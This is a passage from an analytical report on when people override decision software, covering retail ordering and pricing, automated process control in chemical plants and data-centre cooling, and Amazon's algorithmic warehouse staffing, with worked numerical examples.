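The second change raised franchise adherence by about 9.5 percentage points, assuming that adherence in franchises and in Zara's own stores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Zara introduced the change everywhere at once, so if it also raised adherence in Zara's own stores, the estimate is too low.

Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this difference probably arose by chance, because a manager with unusually low adherence in one period tends to move back towards the average in the next, even if the screen stays the same.

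According to IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), managers who deviated more often from the recommendations earned less revenue. The deviations may not have caused the lower revenue, because managers deviated most when goods were selling slowly, and slow sales reduce revenue whatever the manager does. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that Zara's software improved on the old rule. Even so, average adherence remained below 70 per cent after both changes.

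### Overrides at a car-parts retailer

The car-parts trial in the previous section found that overrides helped with new products. Records from a large car-parts retailer in the United States seem at first to confirm this. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* summarises the study by four researchers, including Choi and Forker, who also published a 2022 working paper on the same subject. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for only about 25,000. Software predicts which parts will sell, and a few managers can override its choices.

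In the product category studied, the managers overrode 48 per cent of the recommendations. FM magazine reports that they decided correctly in 53 per cent of all cases, accepted a recommendation they could have improved in about 10 per cent, and overrode the software when they probably shouldn't have in 38 per cent. By these figures, the managers were right about one time in five when they overrode a recommendation and about four times in five when they accepted one.

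The article nevertheless concludes that managers added value for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, and that they chose well when to intervene. But their choices were only slightly selective. The odds of an override were 10 per cent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, so if managers overrode 48 per cent of recommendations for the older part, they would override about 50 per cent for the new one. A rule that allowed overrides only for new or volatile parts would probably be more selective.

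Pressure from store owners made the overrides worse. When managers overrode a recommendation, they reduced the stock in 7 per cent of cases for company-owned stores and 37 per cent for independent stores, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold. The independent owners watched their cash more closely and suspected the software of being a sales ploy. An owner who has to pay for unsold parts may have good reason to stock fewer, so a decision that was wrong for the retailer could still have been right for the owner. The article suggests supplying parts on consignment, so that owners pay for them only when they sell.

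AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary by the study's sponsor, adds that analysts who specialised in choosing the range made worse decisions than generalists. It also says that overrides are valuable when analysts can get varied information that the model can't capture. Generalists may hear more from other parts of the business.

The retailer may be the one in Kesavan and Kushwaha's trial, but the public summaries don't name the company. Both studies concern an American car-parts retailer whose staff could override software recommendations about what stores should stock. The override rate was 48 per cent here and, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 71 per cent in the trial, but different products or years could explain the gap. Until someone establishes that there were two retailers, it is safer not to count the studies as independent confirmation from two companies.

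Other records contradict the finding on volatile demand. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People improved the software's forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. Fildes and colleagues also found that adjustments helped more when sales were steadier.

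The override condition suggests a way to reconcile these results. Demand can be volatile because of events a person can foresee, which make s larger, or because of chance, which makes only u larger. Software may fail to predict sales of a new car part even though a manager knows that dealers are already ordering it. Ice cream sales next Tuesday may depend on weather that nobody can foresee. To learn where overrides help, a company has to find out which kind of volatility it has, and it can't do that from sales figures alone.

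### What an override log should contain

Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues visited had software with a field for notes. Planners used it only occasionally and couldn't explain their past changes from what they had written. None of the companies reviewed why changes had gone in the wrong direction. The researchers recommend having planners choose a reason from a list, which would also discourage changes made without a real reason.

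A useful log records enough information to calculate later what the override gained or lost. The following invented entry uses the carton example, in which a sale earns 3 euros and a leftover carton costs 1 euro.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, with time and software version | 117 cartons, Monday 9:00, version 4.2 |
| Final order and who changed it | 150 cartons, store manager |
| Reason, from a list | Large customer order |
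| Information and its source | Office next door wants 40 cartons, phone call from its manager |
| Expected effect and how long it lasts | 40 extra, this week only |
| Outcome | 131 sold, 19 left over, never sold out |

Ordering the recommended 117 cartons would have missed 14 sales and cost 42 euros. The manager's order cost 19 euros, so her override saved 23. The entry also shows that she may have overestimated the effect of the customer's order, which will help the next time the office calls. Recording how long the effect lasts keeps the software from treating this week's sales as the new baseline.

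If a reduced order sells out, sales understate demand, so the log should also record when the shelf emptied. It should include accepted recommendations and whether anyone looked at them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that a manager who accepts a price may already have had it in mind or may have been persuaded by the recommendation. The company can tell these cases apart by asking managers to enter their own figure for a small random sample of products before they see the recommendation.

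The closer the overrides are to chance, the longer the company has to wait to learn whether changes made for a particular reason go in the right direction more than half the time. If the true rate is 74 per cent, as for the manufacturers' large increases, about 30 changes give it an 80 per cent chance of finding out. If the rate is 55 per cent, as for their small increases, it needs about 780. The list of reasons should therefore be short, because it could take years to collect enough changes in each of ten vague categories.

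Once the log has enough entries, the company can respond differently to each reason for overriding. If managers keep moving orders because of handling work, it can add that work to the software's objective. It can keep allowing overrides based on a customer's phone call if they have improved results. If managers override only because the number looks wrong to them, and the log doesn't show whether this helps, the company can block some of these overrides at random to find out.

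Production planners can use the same approach, but they need data on different outcomes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a study of the hydropower industry by Käki, Kemppainen and Liesiö (2019) among several cases where researchers improved a model after learning why its users deviated from it. In scheduling, moving one job shifts every later job on the machine, so the log has to keep the whole original schedule. An analyst can then replay that schedule with the actual processing times and breakdowns. In maintenance, a fitter who replaces a bearing earlier than the software advised never finds out when it would have failed. Measuring the wear on the old bearing would at least show whether it had much life left.

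## Plants where software adjusts the process directly

A store manager can change an order hours before the lorry leaves, but software in a chemical plant may move a valve every second, so an operator can rarely override an action before it takes effect. Operators influence such software mainly by setting limits beforehand and by switching it off. The best-documented cases come from the cooling of data centres and large buildings, and there is one each from a working chemical plant and a research factory.

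### Layers of control in a chemical plant

Large chemical plants and refineries usually have several layers of control systems. The times and powers in the table are typical but vary between plants.

| Layer | What it does | How often it acts | Who may change what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops | Hold one temperature, flow, pressure or level at its target | About every second | Operators change the target or move the valve by hand; control engineers adjust how strongly the loop reacts |
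| Model predictive control | Adjusts the targets of many loops together | About every minute | Operators switch it on or off and set limits within a wider range fixed by engineers; engineers change the model |
| Economic optimisation | Calculates the most profitable operating point | Every few hours to daily | Planners supply prices and production goals; operators can decline new targets |
| Safety system | Shuts equipment down when a reading passes a danger limit | Continuously | Operators can trigger a shutdown; only authorised engineers can change a limit, after a formal review |

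Economic optimisation sends targets down to model predictive control, which sends targets to the basic control loops. The safety system is separate and usually has its own sensors and valves, so that a fault in the control software can't disable it.

Most basic loops use a formula with three terms:

u = a · e + b · Σe + c · Δe

Here u is the valve or heater setting, e is the gap between the target and the measurement, Σe is the running total of past gaps, and Δe is the latest change in the gap. If a tank is 3 degrees too cold, the first term adds heat at once. The second adds more the longer the tank stays cold, and the third reduces the heat as the gap closes. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, notes that such loops work poorly when several disturbances happen at once or the target changes often, so people have to take over by hand.

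### Looking three steps ahead

Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate the effects of several future actions before it takes the first. In an invented example, a tank of liquid should be at 60°C and must stay between 58 and 62. A heater supplies up to 60 kilowatts, of which 40 just replace the heat the tank loses. Each kilowatt above 40 warms the tank by 0.1 degrees in a ten-minute step. In the third step, a delivery of cold liquid will cool it by 5 degrees. The model is

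Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + 0.1 · (uₖ − 40) − dₖ

where Tₖ is the temperature at the end of step k, uₖ is the heater power and dₖ is the cooling from deliveries. The software chooses the three heater settings that minimise

(T₁ − 60)² + (T₂ − 60)² + (T₃ − 60)²

while keeping the heater and the temperature within their limits. The table compares its plan with a basic loop that, for simplicity, also acts once per step.

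| Step | Basic loop, heater | Basic loop, temperature | Predictive control, heater | Predictive control, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 kW | 60°C | 40 kW | 60°C |
| 2 | 40 kW | 60°C | 55 kW | 61.5°C |
| 3 | 40 kW | 55°C | 60 kW | 58.5°C |

The basic loop reacts only after the temperature has fallen. Even full power throughout the third step would have left the tank at 57 degrees, so the heating has to start earlier.

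The software applies only the first setting in its plan, measures the result and recalculates. Suppose the tank is at 59.4 degrees after the first step instead of 60. The new plan raises the second setting from 55 to 60 kilowatts, which brings the tank to 61.4 degrees before the delivery.

If the delivery fails to arrive and nobody corrects the forecast, full power in the third step will heat the tank to 63.4 degrees, above its limit. An operator who hears that the lorry is stuck can prevent this by removing the delivery from the forecast. The model can also be wrong about the process itself. Yokogawa says that this type of control copes poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and altered machinery.

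### Learning from trial and error

Reinforcement learning, which Long and colleagues used to train their Beer Game agents, does most of its calculation in advance. A program tries out actions many times, usually in a simulator, and receives a score after each one. It gradually forms a policy that aims for the highest total of

r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

where each r is the score at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later scores. For the tank, the score might be minus the squared gap from 60 degrees. After enough simulated deliveries, the policy would heat the tank beforehand without having to calculate a new plan each time.

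The choice of γ can greatly affect how much later savings count. If the software acts every three minutes, it takes 480 steps a day. With a γ of 0.99, a saving one day ahead counts for 0.8 per cent of the same saving now, so tomorrow's cheap electricity would have almost no effect on the program's decisions. With a γ of 0.999, the later saving counts for 62 per cent.

Trial and error is dangerous in a real plant. According to *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with data-centre cooling, a program must encounter enough unsafe states to learn to avoid them. Meta (2022) warns that a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. For chemical processes, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) cites strict safety and quality limits and scarce experimental data. It describes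 predictive control as the more established approach.

Companies therefore let a learned policy act only within set limits and keep a conventional controller ready to take over. A program can also correct unsafe actions before they reach the equipment. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing an unsafe action only as much as a temperature model predicts is needed to make it safe. For example, if the tank is at 61.5 degrees with no delivery due and the policy proposes 60 kilowatts, the correction would reduce the power to 45 kilowatts, which would bring the tank exactly to its limit of 62 degrees. The correction can be wrong if the model or the thermometer is inaccurate.

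### Google's data centres

Google's AI company DeepMind began with software that recommended changes to data-centre cooling. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check its recommendations against operating limits. Data-centre managers decided whether to carry them out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In tests at one live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40 per cent and the site's overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing, fell by 15 per cent. The published graph shows one typical day, when energy use fell after staff turned the recommendations on and rose again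 after they turned them off.

Operators at Google's data centres learned from the software's cooling recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling over more equipment, but told the developers that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google then let the software control the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, the software predicts the effects of possible actions, discards those whose effects it predicts with low confidence, and sends the best remaining action to the site.

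The operators define the safety limits that the software applies before it sends an action. The local control system then checks the action against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the system returns to conventional rules. If the software violates a safety limit, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Google also restricted the software to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

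Cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better after nine months. The 40 per cent figure from 2016 uses a different measure and baseline, so comparing it with the 30 per cent doesn't show the effect of direct control. One operator quoted in VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) said automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

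Sources disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as such because no public first-hand source rules out predictive control. DeepMind researchers, however, have described one of their reinforcement learning programs as similar to this system. Reinforcement learning and predictive control overlap when a program learns its model from data and searches for the best action. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic and Boutilier, 2018) applies both names to a single system. For an operator, the name matters less than which limits apply and what happens when the software fails.

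### Two buildings on alternating days

The best comparison comes from two commercial sites, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their software and Trane's rule-based controller controlled the plants on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers left out the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

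With the software in control, the equipment used 9 per cent less energy than under Trane's rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The comparison was fair because engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the test. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little capacity to spare. The tests ran between seasons, so they may overstate the savings in a hot summer.

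Every five minutes, the software compared up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. To allow for its own uncertainty, it kept an action only if

μ + α · σ ≤ limit

where μ is the average prediction of ten neural networks, σ is how much their predictions differ, and α was set to 1. In the tank example, with a limit of 62 degrees, an action with a prediction of 61.5 and a σ of 0.3 would pass, while one with a σ of 0.8 would not.

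The limits were hard to set. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every rule. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and others ruled out actions that Trane's own controller took. The engineers had to find these conflicts and relax the limits with Trane's help.

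The same thing can happen with the tank. A cautious operator might lower its upper limit from 62 to 60.5 degrees to prevent overheating. The software could then heat the tank to only 60.5 degrees before the delivery, and the temperature would fall to 57.5, below the lower limit.

The past data were also less useful than they looked, because Trane's rules had kept many settings constant. The networks learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and ignored the effects of the settings. The researchers found this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They partly solved the problem by training only on data from days when the new software was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules.

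A building operator had to flip a switch before the software could take control. The rule-based controls took over again if the software broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. The researchers and Trane could also disable the software if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before the software could resume.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

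Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR tested reinforcement learning on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The column, in Yokkaichi, Japan, produces butadiene for synthetic rubber. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators had to control two valves by hand because neither basic control loops nor advanced control could keep the liquid level steady when the weather changed. The new software had to maintain the level and the product quality while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam.

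The companies gave the software control in stages. It first learned in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its decisions against live data and past records, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Next, operators typed the software's valve settings into the control system. The software then moved the valves directly, with the plant's interlocks, which prevent equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold, and other safety functions still in place.

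In early 2022 the software ran the column for 35 days, and the column's products met the standards for shipment. Yokogawa reports that operators only had to monitor the software and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, would adopt the software for regular use after almost a year of testing. The companies report that the software used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and kept operation stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 degrees.

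During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the software, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Plant staff say that operators are now comfortable with it, that people can learn from watching it, and that they can stop it at any time and return to normal operation. But operators who feel they should phone first may hesitate in an emergency, so a company should make clear that they can stop the software without asking.

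The 40 per cent saving in steam is relative to an earlier period of manual control, with no control group, and the announcement doesn't show how production volume, weather or the condition of the column differed between the two periods. The plant could have alternated weeks of manual and automatic control, as the two buildings alternated days, but it would have given up steam savings in the manual weeks.

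Yokogawa's accounts also seem inconsistent about what happened after maintenance. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited as a sign of robustness that the same control model stayed in use after maintenance changed the plant. In a later customer story, it said that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The statements can both be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but until Yokogawa clarifies this, the 2023 claim is weak evidence that the software still works when the plant changes.

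### Better in simulation, worse in the factory

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) is a rare published report of disappointing results. It describes a test on the heating network of the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory, which has a gas boiler, two engines that produce heat and electricity, and a tank that stores heat. A learned policy chose which equipment to run every three minutes, and the researchers compared it with conventional rules.

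| | Rules, simulated | Learned policy, simulated | Rules, real | Learned policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The policy cut costs by 18 per cent over 90 simulated days, but in three days of real operation it cost about 4 per cent more than the rules, was less efficient and let the water get too cool. Emissions were the only measure that improved, and only slightly. The real test was short and the starting temperatures differed, so the small difference in cost may be chance, though the larger temperature shortfall is harder to explain that way.

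The simulator had seemed fairly accurate, with totals for gas and electricity over two days within 5 to 6 per cent of the measured ones. But the policy kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used one of the engines. Lademann and colleagues suggest that the policy lacked forecasts of prices and demand, that the scoring formula gave too little weight to long-term costs, and that γ was too low.

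If the storage temperature left a permitted range (45 to 85 degrees during production), the conventional rules took over until it returned. The target was 70 degrees, so the software could perform quite poorly without triggering the fallback. To catch this, a company also has to compare the software's costs and temperatures with those of the old controller.

### What published savings can show

Later deployments cover more equipment, but almost all are for cooling. Zhan (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports 2,000 hours of experiments at a working data centre, with energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violations of safety limits. The software learned from existing operating records, so it didn't need a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports savings of 20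 per cent in fan energy and 4 per cent in water for one pilot region. Cui, Yap and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale*, describe cooling software that runs on more than 10,000 rooftop units at over 200 sites. This shows that a company can run such software widely, but it isn't evidence about chemical plants, where an error can release something toxic.

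Nearly all these figures come from companies that developed, sold or used the software. These companies have the best access to the data but also the strongest reasons to publish good results. If true savings averaged 3 per cent across all sites, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and only sites that saved more than 10 per cent published, about one site in five would publish and the published savings would average about 14 per cent. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), an assessment from outside these projects, cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can expect.

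Energy savings are also weak evidence about rare dangers, and a year without an accident is too short to rule them out, just as 30 trial runs were too few for the ordering agents. Evidence of safety must therefore come mainly from tests of the limits, the fallback and the separate shutdown system.

### Controllers switched off and floods of alarms

Operators have long switched off conventional automation too. Yokogawa says that at many companies' plants, experienced operators have to halt automatic control and change settings in situations such as when rain suddenly cools the equipment. These interventions may make good use of information the automation lacks, or they may be a sign that engineers need to update the model. The published accounts of Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi column don't give the share of hours in which operators took over, which would be the closest equivalent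 to adherence.

Even that share could mislead, because an operator who distrusts the tank's controller can narrow its permitted range to between 59.9 and 60.1 degrees. The controller would then be switched on all day but could no longer heat the tank before a delivery. A plant should therefore also record how often a limit holds the software back, who set the limit and why.

When automatic control fails, operators may face many alarms at once. In a hypothetical plant, a cooling pump stops. Within three minutes, temperatures, pressures and levels in the connected equipment pass their limits and set off 90 alarms. All 90 are correct, but only one identifies the failed pump. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators rather than help them.

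False alarms teach operators to ignore alarms. If each of a plant's 2,000 alarms goes off needlessly once every 100 days, operators hear an average of 20 false alarms a day. Engineers can remove alarms that require no action, rank the others and hide those that follow from a known fault. But a program that hides 89 alarms after a pump stops might also hide the alarm for a real leak that happens at the same time.

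### What is left for operators to decide

Nobody can approve each adjustment of a basic control loop, because the adjustments come every second. Google's system made a decision every five minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. An operator would have time to approve each one, but judging it would mean predicting how thousands of sensor readings would respond. Google's operators found even carrying out the recommendations too much work. At Yokkaichi, having operators enter every value was useful as a temporary test, but continuing it would have kept most of the workload that the companies wanted to remove.

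Operators and engineers can still set the limits, as long as someone checks how the limits interact. They can also recognise unusual states that the model leaves out. The managers of the two buildings could judge a situation on sight even if they had never written down the rule. In a chemical plant, an operator may smell a leak, hear a failing pump or know that a contractor has opened the wrong valve. To use this knowledge, the operator needs a quick way to correct an input or tighten a limit, and enough practice to know what the change will do.

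A decision to stop can mean stopping the software, which hands control to a fallback, or stopping the process, which brings the equipment to a safe state. In the two buildings, conventional rules took over when the software stopped, so nobody had to adjust the cooling by hand. At Yokkaichi, conventional automation had never managed the two valves, so the fallback probably depends on operators who can still control them manually. Bainbridge would expect that skill to fade without practice.

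## Company cases, surveys and interviews

A control-room log may record that an operator switched the software off at 14:10, but not that he had heard a pump failing. To find out why people follow or resist software, researchers and journalists have to ask them or read what they wrote to each other at the time. Such accounts reveal motives and can explain step by step how a system goes wrong. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because newspapers rarely report on warehouses where managers follow the recommendations without trouble. They also can't show why a company's results improved or worsened, since companies usually change several things at once.

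### Warehouse staffing recalculated every three minutes

BusinessLIVE's *Amazon machines rule as workers buckle at flagship fulfilment centre* (2021) describes an Amazon warehouse near Seattle where software determined how many people the night shift needed in the holiday season. Amazon's algorithms also set productivity targets and flagged workers who missed them. Amazon said that most of its warehouse processes allowed for human oversight or intervention.

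In June 2026 Business Insider reported, citing internal documents, that Amazon was testing software that moves people around a warehouse during a shift (summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*, 2026). The program, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. According to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish article on the same documents, Amazon's analysts found that many warehouses missed their productivity targets while people stood at stations that had temporarily run out of work.

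There is a sound mathematical reason to expect savings from moving people. Suppose a warehouse has ten areas, and the number of people each one needs varies with a standard deviation of 2. If nobody can move, each area needs 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3, people above its average to have enough 95 per cent of the time. That makes 33 spare people in all. If people can move freely and the workloads vary independently, busy and quiet areas partly cancel out, and the whole warehouse needs only

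1.645 × 2 × √10 ≈ 10

spare people. The saving shrinks if all areas get busy together, as they might before Christmas, or if people need a long time to walk from one to another. A manager who answers only for her own area may not care about it at all. A spare worker protects her from a sudden rush, while the warehouse as a whole pays for the idle time.

According to the documents, the potential savings are nearly 7 million labour hours and 193 million dollars a year. That is about 28 dollars an hour, so the dollar figure looks like the hours removed in a model multiplied by the cost of labour. Such a calculation would not establish whether real warehouses could do without those hours. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not real productivity.

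Accounts of the project's size also differ. Dagens PS reports a plan to introduce the software at all of Amazon's robotic distribution centres in North America within the year. Amazon said in July that it was only testing the technology at a small number of sites in the United States. Both statements can be true, since Amazon could be running a small pilot while planning a wider rollout.

### Managers who wanted it switched off

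Business Insider's second report, in July, drew on further documents and Slack messages. 凤凰网's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary, describes an exchange shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, which stops managers from freely departing from the software's plan. One warehouse manager asked the team to turn enforcement off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager replied that the team would turn it off for now.

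Some managers wanted warehouse leaders to have that switch themselves. In terms of the four powers described earlier, enforcement had taken away much of the leaders' power to alter the plan, and a product team that they had to reach by chat held the power to stop the software. If that team had taken ten minutes to answer, the software could have made about three more rounds of moves.

The managers' complaints have different causes and would need different remedies. The complaints in the table come from the leaked material, while the other two columns are an interpretation.

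| Complaint | Possible cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts staff after a brief dip in volume | It reacts too fast, or lacks news that the manager has | Wait longer before moving people; let managers enter the news |
| It takes people away from urgent work | The objective leaves out urgency | Add deadlines to the objective |
| Workers can't take new tasks while the systems synchronise | Software fault | Repair it before enforcing anything |
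| Packages circle the building instead of going through the first time | The software ignores what a move does further down the line | Include the later stages in the calculation |
| It doesn't know who is good at what | Missing data | Record skills, within legal limits |
| It recommends fewer people than the area needs | Wrong forecast, or a manager holding on to spare staff | Compare results with and without the extra people |

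The complaint about brief dips is plausible. Suppose volume falls for nine minutes, the software reacts after three, and the walk to another area takes four minutes each way. The worker arrives at minute 7. Even if she turns round immediately, she gets back at minute 11, two minutes after volume has recovered, without having done any work in the other area. The software could avoid this by moving people only when volume has stayed low for several calculations in a row, but workers would then stand idle for longer during long dips. A manager who knows that a lorry is ten minutes late can estimate the length of the dip straight away.

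One manager asked whether the software took into account that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and weighs less than 100 pounds. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* takes "chasing" to mean chasing packages. The manager had private information if he had watched both of them do the job, but if he was guessing from their age and build, his view was a prejudice and Henrietta may have been quicker than he thought. Amazon could settle the question by measuring how each worker performs at each task, but it would have to track people even more closely.

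Some managers did more than ignore the recommendations. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses assigned too many people, exploited loopholes in the system, and hid working hours by manually changing time records. Hidden hours also distort later staffing plans. For example, if 20 people in one area work ten hours each and handle 20,000 packages, they handle 100 packages per hour of work. If the manager books two of them to another area, the records show 180 hours and a rate of 111. Software that learns from these records will send 18 people the next time 20,000 packages are due, but at their true rate they will handle only 18,000. The manager will see correctly that the plan was wrong and conclude that the software can't plan for her area, although her own changes to the records caused the error.

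Amazon rejects the report's premise. A spokesperson said that managers remain responsible for final staffing decisions and that the software gives them better information. He said the documents came from an early stage of planning, the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and the Slack channel had only a handful of managers and existed to collect feedback on the pilot. The channel's purpose matters because people mostly use a feedback channel to report problems.

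However, it does not explain the plans for enforcement, which Amazon's own staff wrote. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." According to 凤凰网, a roadmap included limits on how far managers could deviate, and one measure of success for the year was a fall in manual interventions. That measure would count any drop in overrides as success, even if the overrides were good ones.

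### Does software have to be obeyed before anyone can measure it?

Besides citing the savings, Amazon's planners wrote that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers are required to follow its plan. If managers change half the plan, a bad shift may result from the software's errors or from their changes.

Amazon could check much of its staffing software without enforcing any of the moves it recommends, because forecasts can be compared with what happened. If the software expects 12,000 packages between two and three o'clock and 10,500 arrive, the forecast was 1,500 too high, wherever the manager put her people. Fildes and colleagues compared software forecasts with actual sales in this way, even though planners had changed most of the forecasts.

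The effect of a move is harder to measure, because the records don't show what a refused move would have achieved. Price overrides are hard to judge for the same reason, and Amazon's planners were right about this.

But enforcing every recommendation in every warehouse would only turn the problem round. The figure the company needs is

benefit = average output with enforcement − average output with managers free to override

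With enforcement everywhere, the second term is missing, and a rise in output could have other causes.

Amazon therefore needs enforcement during some whole shifts, chosen at random. It couldn't randomise single moves, as Zalando did with price overrides, because a move at 10:00 changes the situation at 10:03. If output per hour varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 8 per cent, Amazon needs about 250 shifts with enforcement and 250 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2 per cent difference. Ten warehouses with two shifts a day would reach that number in 25 days if every shift were independent of the others, though it would take somewhat longer in practice. A company already running a pilot could easily do this.

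The analysts would also have to keep every enforced shift in the comparison, including those in which someone asked for the software to be switched off. Suppose enforcement raises output by 3 per cent in 90 shifts out of 100. In the other ten it goes badly wrong, output falls by 20 per cent, and the team turns it off. The average gain is then

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7 per cent

An analyst who dropped the ten shifts because the software "wasn't running" would report 3 per cent.

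Even a fair trial would compare enforcement only with letting managers override freely. It would not test intermediate rules, such as the limit of two changes per vending machine, which did better than free overrides. A similar rule for a warehouse might let each manager refuse a few moves per shift. Managers would then have a reason to save their refusals for problems like the late lorry, and Amazon would learn which recommendations they objected to most.

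### The workers whom the software moves

Managers can override a recommendation, but the workers they supervise are further from the decision. Fairwork (2024), a research project that assesses working conditions, describes an Amazon worker it calls Aleah, who has to work fast enough to meet a target set by an algorithm. Workers call this target "the rate". Aleah doesn't really know how the software calculates it, only that falling short can lead to coaching and possibly to disciplinary action. Managers track each worker's performance in a program called ADAPT (Associate Development and Performance Tracker).

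A target like this could conflict with software that keeps moving people between stations. A worker who changes stations five times in a ten-hour shift and loses six minutes each time loses half an hour, or 5 per cent of the shift. If she normally handles 100 packages an hour, her average would fall to 95, unless the calculation leaves out the time spent walking. She may also be slower at a task she rarely does. She therefore has reason to resist a move that helps the warehouse, and a manager who rejects the move may be protecting her as well as the area's output.

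*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research on Amazon's warehouses to examine how workers deal with such systems, including how they react to managers' interventions and productivity demands. Cheon and Erickson chose a traditional workplace because research on algorithmic management had mostly studied gig workers, such as drivers who get their jobs through an app. The "work games" of the title are a long-standing idea in the sociology of work. Workers who can't change a target may turn reaching it, or getting round it, into a kind of game, which makes the shift more bearable and gives them back a little control.

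This method can reveal behaviour that people hide. A worker who has found a way to make her rate look better is unlikely to tell her manager, but she might tell a researcher she has known for a year. A log of scans would show only the improved figure. Estimating how many of Amazon's workers do this requires a different method, because people who talk to researchers for that long may be unusually critical or resourceful.

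The software may also be changing what managers know about their staff. BusinessLIVE cites American labour statistics showing that a logistics warehouse manager supervised about 10 workers in 2012 and almost twice as many by 2020. Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive, said the company had noticed some bosses becoming little more than "faces behind laptops" who did not engage with their workers. Such a manager has little private information about who is good at what. Enforcing the software's recommendations would then waste little knowledge, but only because earlier automation had already reduced what managers knew.

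### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford executives say the company lost such knowledge and had to pay to regain it. In June 2026 Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. IBTimes UK's *Ford Says 350 Veterans Helped Reduce New-Car Problems by 21%* (2026) reports that many experienced engineers had left before anyone could capture their knowledge in the systems meant to replace them. The automated tools then reinforced flawed assumptions instead of catching defects.

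An invented case shows how this can happen. The chosen plug meets the written requirement to withstand 85°C. An engineer who worked on the previous van remembers that in the long version the plug sits next to the exhaust and reaches 110°C. Nobody wrote this down, because she was always present when it mattered. After she leaves, the tool approves the plug because it meets the written requirement.

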